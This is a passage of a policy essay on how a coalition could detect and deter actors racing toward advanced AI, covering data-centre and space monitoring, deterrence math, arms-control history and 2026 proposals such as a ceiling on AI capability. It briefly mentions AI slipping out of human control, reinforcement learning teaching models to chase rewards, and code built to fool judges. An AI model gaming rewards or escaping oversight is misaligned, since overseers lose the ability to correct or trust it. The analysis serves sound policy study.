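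Cooling equipment is the main feature that identifies large data centres in satellite images. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment of a 1-megawatt data centre looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt data centre fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

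Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips. If an AI able to run self-expanding industry took 100,000 chips to train today, and that number halved every year, a 10,000-chip site would be enough after 3.3 years, a 1,000-chip site after 6.6 and the container after ten. If chips also doubled in performance every two years, the times would fall to 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6 years. Self-metering chips would take 5.5 to 8 years to become widespread, even if work on them began now. They would still be useful then, because they work as well in a container as in a huge data centre. But Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to gain time for building defences.

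A holdout that wants to outgrow the world can't stay in a container, though. If its economy doubles every year, it has to keep doubling its mines, power stations and factories, which are hard to hide from satellites. The hidden stage is dangerous mainly because the holdout could use it to develop better technology. It would then grow faster once it started building, and the coalition would have less time to stop it after noticing the first factories.

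### Too many alarms

There are also many more small sites than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses draw a similar amount of power to the small sites.

The table assumes that a test wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites, which may be optimistic. One classifier recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for power monitoring.

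| Honest sites watched | False alarms from one test | If two independent tests must agree | If three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 75 | 4 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |

If one more site is cheating and each test has a 95 percent chance of catching it, a single test of the smallest group produces about 50 false alarms for each real one. Requiring three tests to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms in that group, but lowers the chance of catching the cheating site to 86 percent. Repeating a test brings false alarms back, because an honest site given the same test every month has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once a year, if the errors are independent.

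Each alarm has to be investigated, and governments limit how many inspections they allow. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. As War on the Rocks explains, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. With seven inspections a year, a coalition monitoring 1,000 sites could follow up every alarm only if the yearly false-alarm rate per site stayed below 0.7 percent. For 30,000 sites, the rate would have to stay below 0.023 percent.

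When evidence is ambiguous, a coalition could avoid accusing honest members by first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only then demanding a temporary shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence like this. Each step would use up some of the time the coalition has to respond.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a member. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the convention had, and still has, no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products.

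In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government soon voiced suspicions, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. No inspector could demand to see the military laboratory nearby. The first conclusive witness to the Soviet biological weapons programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 researchers showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

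Biological weapons production was hard to prove because a fermenter can also make beer or vaccines. War on the Rocks contrasts fermenters with missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. Data centres fall somewhere in between, because large ones are easy to see but can do almost any kind of computing.

The Soviet case is also a warning about relying on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues say that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, who would all have to keep a violation secret. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands. If 30,000 people worked on it for 14 years before one of them provided conclusive evidence, there was one such leak per 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 300 staff would have one such leak every 1,400 years on average.

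This calculation is crude, and people with legal protection and a reward for coming forward would surely talk sooner than Soviet scientists did. But a holdout that chose its staff carefully and punished disloyalty could plausibly keep a secret for the roughly three years it might need.

### The illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Countries reported close to zero production from 2006 onward.

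But measurements showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell only about half as fast. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using it.

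A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because few stations could detect emissions from other parts of the world.

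Emissions then fell quickly. Annual emissions from eastern China dropped by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the violations. Annual global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000. China had tightened enforcement after the discovery, and the treaty also allowed for trade penalties.

Scientists detected this violation without visiting any factories, because CFC-11 released in Shandong eventually reaches every monitoring station on Earth. But they announced it more than five years after the extra emissions began, and took another year to measure where the emissions came from. Because the ozone layer recovers over decades, this was early enough to limit the damage, but it would have been too late for a coalition with a response window of 3.3 years. An AI training run also gives off nothing as distinctive as CFC-11. Nearly all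 the electricity it uses becomes heat, which is hard to tell apart from the heat of other industry.

### Watching space

Heat is easier to detect in space. Satellites that watch for missile attacks can see the hot exhaust of any large rocket, so a secret launch is close to impossible. Radar and telescopes then track objects as small as about 10 centimetres across in low orbit, and about a metre across in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up.

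Coverage is much patchier further out, so a holdout's first few collectors could easily go unnoticed there. In January 2025 astronomers announced a new asteroid, then withdrew the announcement within a day after realising it was the car SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018. Surveys have found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but by 2025 they had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres.

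The three-stage model's author puts the chance of building a Dyson swarm in secret at 20 percent, which may be too high. Thin collectors are hard to see edge-on, but a collector has to face the Sun to work at full power. If it orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, it is edge-on to the Earth only briefly, twice for every lap it gains on the Earth. In the asteroid belt, at 2.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector facing the Sun is always within 24 degrees of facing the Earth too. The far side of the Sun is also a poor hiding place, because anything orbiting faster or slower than the Earth eventually comes back into view.

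Early detection would leave years to respond. Growing from 100 square kilometres of collectors to a swarm that catches a thousandth of the Sun's light takes about 40 doublings. That is roughly 27 years if the swarm doubles every eight months, or a little over three years if it doubles every month.

Deciding what the collectors are for could take longer than finding them, since the builder could claim that they only powered an asteroid mine. A coalition could avoid that argument by limiting the area of collectors that anyone may build without permission. Telescopes could then help show whether a builder had exceeded the limit, whatever it said the collectors were for.

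## What would deter a holdout?

Finding a holdout's first factories or collectors achieves nothing unless the coalition then acts. If potential holdouts expect it to act, many may never start expanding. But an actor that could gain a great deal might take the risk anyway.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose membership in the coalition is worth R to an actor. If the actor expands and nobody stops it, it gains G. If the coalition stops it, it loses L. With a chance p that the coalition stops it, expanding is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The actor does better by staying a member if R is larger than that, which means

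p > (G − R) / (G + L)

If G is 100, R is 10 and L is 50, the coalition needs a better than 60 percent chance of stopping the actor. If G rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, it needs about 94 percent.

| Chance of stopping the actor needed to deter it | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership worth 10, penalty of 50 | 60 percent | 94 percent | 99.4 percent |
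| Membership worth 10, penalty of 500 | 15 percent | 66 percent | 95 percent |
| Membership worth half the prize, penalty of 50 | 33 percent | 48 percent | 50 percent |
| Membership worth nine-tenths of the prize, penalty of 50 | 7 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

A fixed penalty deters less as the prize grows, and an actor can't lose more than it has. For example, an actor might own 1 percent of the world's resources and have a chance to win the other 99 percent. If it values every unit of resources equally and gets nothing extra from membership, it will risk everything it owns unless the chance of failure is at least 99 percent.

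If the coalition promises each member a share of the future, membership can become more valuable as the prize grows. How well this deters an actor depends on how quickly its wants are satisfied. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare a future in which humans get all the resources with one in which they get 0.01 percent and digital minds get the rest. They think ordinary people might find the second at least 90 percent as desirable, because advanced AI would make even that small share enormously valuable. A coalition that could guarantee such a share would need only about a 10 percent chance of stopping someone with ordinary human tastes to deter them.

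Assadi warns that this kind of satisfaction depends on present-day human psychology, which could change. An actor that wants as much as possible values 0.01 percent of the resources at only 0.01 percent of the whole, so the promise hardly affects the threshold. Threats to individuals may also fail against groups of AIs that would sacrifice any of their members for a common goal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to target the group's goal, or whoever created the group.

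Prevention avoids these difficulties. If the coalition controls the only supply of advanced chips, or can shut down any factory before it grows, p is close to 1 and the actor gains nothing by trying, whatever it wants. But p is the product of the chances that the coalition notices in time, agrees to act and succeeds. To reach 94 percent overall, each of the three has to be about 98 percent. A monitoring system that catches 86 percent of cheats, like the three-test rule for data centres, could deter an actor playing for 100 if the coalition then stopped at least 70 percent of those it caught. Even stopping all of them wouldn't deter an actor playing for 1,000.

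### Would the coalition carry out its threat?

Deterrence depends on the holdout's own estimate of p, and the holdout may doubt that the coalition will act. Suppose the coalition would lose 20 by stopping the holdout but avoid a loss of 60. Its threat to act is then believable. But if the holdout could retaliate and inflict a further loss of 100, the coalition would be better off leaving it alone, and the holdout can work this out too.

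Harsher threats can make this worse. In the example with a prize of 100, a penalty of 50 deters an actor that thinks the coalition has a 65 percent chance of imposing it. A penalty of 200 would need only a 30 percent chance to deter the actor, but if imposing it would also start a war, the actor might put the chance at 20 percent and go ahead.

Even when the coalition would gain by acting, each member may wait for another to bear the burden, as the ninety-nine small members did in the earlier enforcement example. States sometimes accept losses to punish one rival and discourage the next. That motive disappears if the holdout is about to gain permanent dominance, since there may be no next rival. The coalition's reason to act is strongest early, when stopping the holdout still protects something and the holdout has little to retaliate with.

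Members also need to believe that the coalition will leave them alone if they comply. Suppose a compliant member still has a 20 percent chance of being attacked and losing 50 instead of gaining 10. In the first example, this reduces the value of membership from 10 to −2 and raises the required chance of stopping a defector from 60 to 68 percent.

Promises of this kind are hard to make between states. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But the second can't be sure the first won't use its new resources to demand more.

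### Making non-members pay

A threatened penalty is more credible if imposing it does the coalition little harm. Some trade penalties meet this condition, and the economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how they might support a climate agreement. Members of his proposed club would each keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, by any method they chose, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

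Without such a penalty, countries do very little, because a country acting only for itself ignores the harm its emissions do abroad. If ten equal countries share the damage equally, each sets a carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. Nordhaus estimates that with countries' actual sizes, the average price would be about 12 percent of that level. Voluntary coalitions in his simplified model are as small as those in the earlier pollution models. In his fuller model, a fairly low tariff attracts wide membership if the agreed carbon price is no more than about $50 a tonne.

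Nordhaus left out retaliation. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) lets non-members retaliate with their own tariffs, and calculates the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. If the European Union and the United States start the club, that price is $53 a tonne and global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, about two-thirds of what the best possible global carbon tax would achieve. Since every country joins, the club never has to impose its tariffs.

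In their model, a tariff's effect also depends on how governments use it. If they tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, but don't offer to drop the tax when a country joins, they achieve only 3.4 percent of what the best worldwide tax would. A tariff that ends when a country joins works better because it changes what other governments do at home.

These results come from models, and no government has tried a club with penalties of this kind. A uniform tariff on outsiders would also be hard to reconcile with existing trade rules, though *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a version meant to comply with them.

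A tariff has an advantage over a penalty for getting caught, because an open holdout pays it whether or not the coalition ever stops it. If T is the cost of lost trade, the condition becomes

p > (G − R − T) / (G + L)

If the prize is 100, a T of 30 lowers the required chance of stopping the holdout from 60 to 40 percent. If T is as large as G − R, nobody has to stop the holdout, because it gains nothing by staying out even if it succeeds. A climate club can reach this point because a country that stays out saves only the cost of cutting its own emissions.

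With a prize of 1,000, the same T lowers the required chance only from 94 to 91 percent. Trade penalties also weaken as the holdout learns to make what it used to buy, and a member that cheats in secret doesn't face them until somebody notices. They therefore work best against actors that still depend on the coalition's markets and have a modest amount to gain by leaving.

### Deposits and treaty machines

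Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that governments joining environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance, rather than pay fines after breaking the rules. A third party would hold each deposit and return it only if the government complied. Assadi suggests extending this to other agreements, including peace treaties. Deposits deal with part of the credibility problem, because the coalition doesn't have to fight or give up trade to collect the penalty.

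A deposit adds to L. In the example with a prize of 100, a deposit of 150 would halve the required chance of stopping a defector, from 60 to 30 percent. With a prize of 1,000, it would take a deposit of 600 just to bring the required chance back down to 60 percent, and many actors wouldn't have that much. A deposit also can't deter an actor that never signs, because that actor deposits nothing.

Somebody also has to hold the money and decide whether a member has broken the rules. Assadi notes that decentralised escrow services based on cryptography already exist, though they are mostly used for ransomware and other crimes, and might one day be reliable enough for governments. Cryptography could stop the holder from stealing the deposit, but someone would still have to determine whether a suspicious building was a hospital or a data centre.

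Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more ambitious remedy called "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, including agreements that require too much judgement for an ordinary contract. Many would need at least human-level intelligence. A treaty bot with the means to stop a holdout would act even if the coalition's members hesitated, so a potential holdout couldn't count on them hesitating.

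Rivals would first have to trust the machine. They could build it together and make sure both understood how it worked, but one side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. A hidden trick would then be less likely to succeed, but the less skilled side may not be able to build a good enough machine.

Assadi doubts that adversaries can safely write software together, and cites a contest that tested something similar. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, on a problem in which two disarming countries would scan objects and compare them with a real warhead. The software would answer only "yes" or "no", so that the scan revealed no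 secrets. Contestants had to write this software so that it secretly approved fake warheads.

The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this change. But as Assadi notes, one side could still exploit a mistake about what the proof had established.

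The contest involved a small program that people could read line by line. A treaty bot built from neural networks might be far harder to check, and Assadi thinks such systems may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. Even if the machine were trustworthy, an armed holdout could still retaliate, and if the holdout misjudged the machine, nobody could call off the war. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, and they acknowledge that the same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

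### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and similar gases, is the best example of trade penalties and payments bringing every country into an agreement. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They could exempt a country that met the limits without joining, so the penalty depended more on a country's behaviour than on its membership.

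Developing countries that used little of these gases got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the added cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and it now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

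In the formula, the trade limits raised T, the fund raised R, and G was small. A country that kept using CFCs saved some money on refrigerators and foam, but it didn't gain power over its neighbours. Substitutes soon became available, and some CFC makers could profit from selling them. Several rich countries also expected protecting the ozone layer to be worth far more than their own costs, so they had good reason to act even before everyone joined.

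Assadi counts the campaign against CFCs as a success for coordination without a world government. The campaign shows that every country can agree to join when staying out has few rewards. But joining didn't guarantee compliance, since producers in eastern China made CFC-11 illegally even though China was a member.

### The nuclear treaty

A holdout stands to gain more from nuclear weapons than from CFCs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty falls just short of universal membership. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* counts 191 parties, including the Holy See, Palestine, and North Korea, whose status the other parties dispute. Only four United Nations members have never joined: South Sudan, which has no nuclear weapons; India and Pakistan, which have tested them; and Israel, which is widely believed to have them.

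The treaty's inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can help a country with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help if the country seeks a bomb. Assadi calls such rewards and penalties weak, and adds that if global institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government.

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons haven't done so. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* argues that many more countries would probably have armed themselves without the treaty. That is plausible, but many of them also had powerful allies or no pressing need for nuclear weapons, so the treaty can't be the only reason they didn't build them.

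North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council has repeatedly sanctioned it for its six nuclear tests. CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that in May 2026 its UN envoy said outside pressure would not change its status as a nuclear power. The sanctions were costly, but North Korea's leaders apparently valued keeping the bomb more than avoiding them.

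Iran is a test of what happens when the enforcers disagree. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, because Iran had refused to let inspectors into certain sites. This time Russia and China, each of which can veto council action, voted against the report. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act.

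By then, Israel and the United States had tried to stop Iran by force. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Later that month, the two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites, damaging the programme. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. It has since let them visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones, and the IAEA can no longer verify what has happened to the nuclear material there.

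They may also have reduced the value of membership. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's security committee argues that the treaty has brought Iran no benefit and has not protected it from attack. Iran's critics would answer that it was already breaking the rules. But other countries may doubt the value of membership when they see that North Korea left, built a bomb and escaped invasion, while Iran stayed in and was bombed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian politicians were still arguing about whether to leave.

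The treaty's members have also struggled to agree on a public response. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance and all mention of North Korea's weapons programme from the draft, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

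The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived for more than half a century with a few nuclear-armed states outside it because nuclear weapons don't make a country's economy grow faster. A coalition trying to stop competitive selection could tolerate fewer holdouts, because a holdout could outgrow the coalition.

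## How do current proposals for limiting AI deal with those who do not join?

Proposals for limiting advanced AI differ on how to treat holdouts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that members could enforce on non-members by military means. Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states could hold each other back without a treaty by threatening sabotage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that democracies get ahead and then offer terms to others. He now wants the leading developers to slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

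| Proposal | Who has to take part | What it limits | Treatment of outsiders | If an outsider races ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Training runs, AI research and unmonitored chips | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment | Sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes |
| Mutual sabotage (2025) | Nobody signs anything | Bids for dominance through AI | The same threat as for everyone else | Attacks on its AI project |
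| Coalition of democracies (2024) | Democracies | Rivals' access to chips | A share of the benefits if they stop competing | The coalition relies on its own lead |
| Pacing the frontier (2026) | Developers in democracies, then China | The speed of progress | Export controls and protection against copying | Export controls are meant to prevent this |
| Agreed ceiling (2026) | Leading developers | How far AI exceeds people | Undecided | Undecided |

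### A treaty with force behind it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

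The treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, which would run its governing council and try to bring in every other state. Members would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so repeating that run would be illegal. Members would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, in just over four years a run at the legal limit would match a run from today that used a hundred times as much computing.

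Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to complete a banned training run. But the limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower, so the same chips would reach it in about five months. A holdout could therefore illegally improve an existing model with a cluster too small to require monitoring.

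States that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government.

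Only members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. A non-member with nuclear weapons could retaliate, and the treaty would do little to reduce that risk. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in the other potential developers or suppress their projects. This is plausible for most countries, because they can't make advanced chips themselves.

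The terms are very unequal, though. The council's members could amend the treaty without any other state's consent, and the two founders would decide who else joined the council. India, which rejected the nuclear treaty as discriminatory, might say the same about this one. Surprise inspections would require consensus on the council, so either founder could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on spies.

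Leaving the proposed agreement would be harder than leaving the nuclear treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it left, members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger safeguard, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

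A state that broke the rules would still have its chips on the first day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give everyone far more warning, since a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the safe uses of today's AI. Their plan therefore leaves less time to respond than it could, and how much less depends on how quickly the members would act. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for any of these measures.

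### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival getting close to AI that could dominate everyone else, it could disable the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. If every major power expected this, none would gain much by trying to build such AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say such a standoff may soon exist anyway, and that careful management could keep it stable.

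Deterrence by threat of sabotage doesn't require anyone to join, so no state can become a holdout by refusing. This is an advantage over a treaty, because a government that would never admit inspectors may still fear sabotage. But rivals have to know how far a project has progressed, and a state that acts on suspicion may attack a data centre doing ordinary commercial work.

The smaller penalty under MAIM also weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence, since a state risks losing an AI project rather than its cities. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000 and losing the project would be a loss of 50. By the earlier deterrence formula, with no benefits of membership to lose, rivals would need a 95 percent chance of stopping the project to deter the state. The state can also try again. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one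 of five attempts escapes sabotage is about two-thirds.

Raising the penalty would mean threatening more than the project, which would make a wider war more likely. Even a limited attack could start one if the victim mistook it for the beginning of a larger attack. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on similar threats but spells out when members may use force, because they think clear rules deter better. Without a treaty, rivals would have to work out through warnings and private talks which actions would be met with force, and they might disagree about who had taken them.

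MAIM would also leave much of the first-expander argument unanswered, because sabotage is a response to a sudden bid for dominance. A holdout that reinvested more of its output each year, in ordinary factories, might never do anything alarming enough to provoke an attack.

### Getting ahead first

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and scale up its AI quickly. The coalition would then use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits as a reward. More and more countries would accept, until the last rivals found it better to stop competing than to face a stronger opponent alone.

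Such a coalition tries to become the first expander itself, so the advantage that usually goes to a holdout would go to the coalition. It doesn't hold back during the race, but it could do so later, once it had overwhelming power. The plan therefore depends on getting through the race safely.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected in 2024 that this was a delusion. He argued that nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than people, so whichever country built it would lose control of it. He wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards, since neither would gain from that outcome. In late 2025 his institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

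Amodei has since moved towards restraint, but not as far as Tegmark. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to extend this coordination to the rest of the world. Meanwhile, the United States would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

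Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds an outline for legislation but still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In effect, his proposal lets democracies slow down only as far as their lead over possible holdouts allows. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

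That lead wouldn't cover many delays. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. If each wait delayed the next generation by 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The delays might shorten the lead by less than this, since developers could do other work while they waited.

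Some domestic developers could also fall outside the limits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million or annual research spending above $1 billion. A company that spent $900 million a year on research and sold very little would be exempt, however capable its models were. Anthropic proposes to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually to base them on what models can do.

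Other companies have been more welcoming than governments. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. The White House has nevertheless taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

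China can reasonably object that Amodei's plan asks it to agree to stay behind, because he wants its cooperation while the United States withholds the chips it would need to catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China might accept the terms, as Amodei hoped in 2024. It might also speed up or try sabotage before the advantage became permanent, and nothing in Amodei's plan would make it safer for China to wait.

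### An agreed ceiling

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed this because even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it became too capable for people to understand.

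To measure capability, they favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, explains perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

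A lower figure means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in this formula, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 and 40 percent, respectively. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at 0.76, which would be about 47 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

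Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that the measure misses too much. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) summarises his comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks after it has learned to predict text. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 (log-perplexity 0.876, capability score 137) but allowed the higher-scoring o3 (log-perplexity 0.902, capability score 149).

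The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart, so OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by means other than lowering perplexity. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate the figure, and that limiting it alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would rather combine tests of finished models with embedded auditors, checks on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and a delay before a new model helps to build the next.

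The choice of measure affects how well a coalition could monitor a developer that hadn't signed. OpenAI calculates perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders can't check its figures or easily compare them with their own. But a coalition could run Kaplan's capability tests on any model a holdout sold or published, without the holdout's permission. Neither measure would help with a model the holdout kept secret.

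Measuring a holdout's progress wouldn't stop it, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman leave open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. They do recognise the competitive problem. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Common standards would protect cautious companies from this disadvantage only against rivals that also adopted them.

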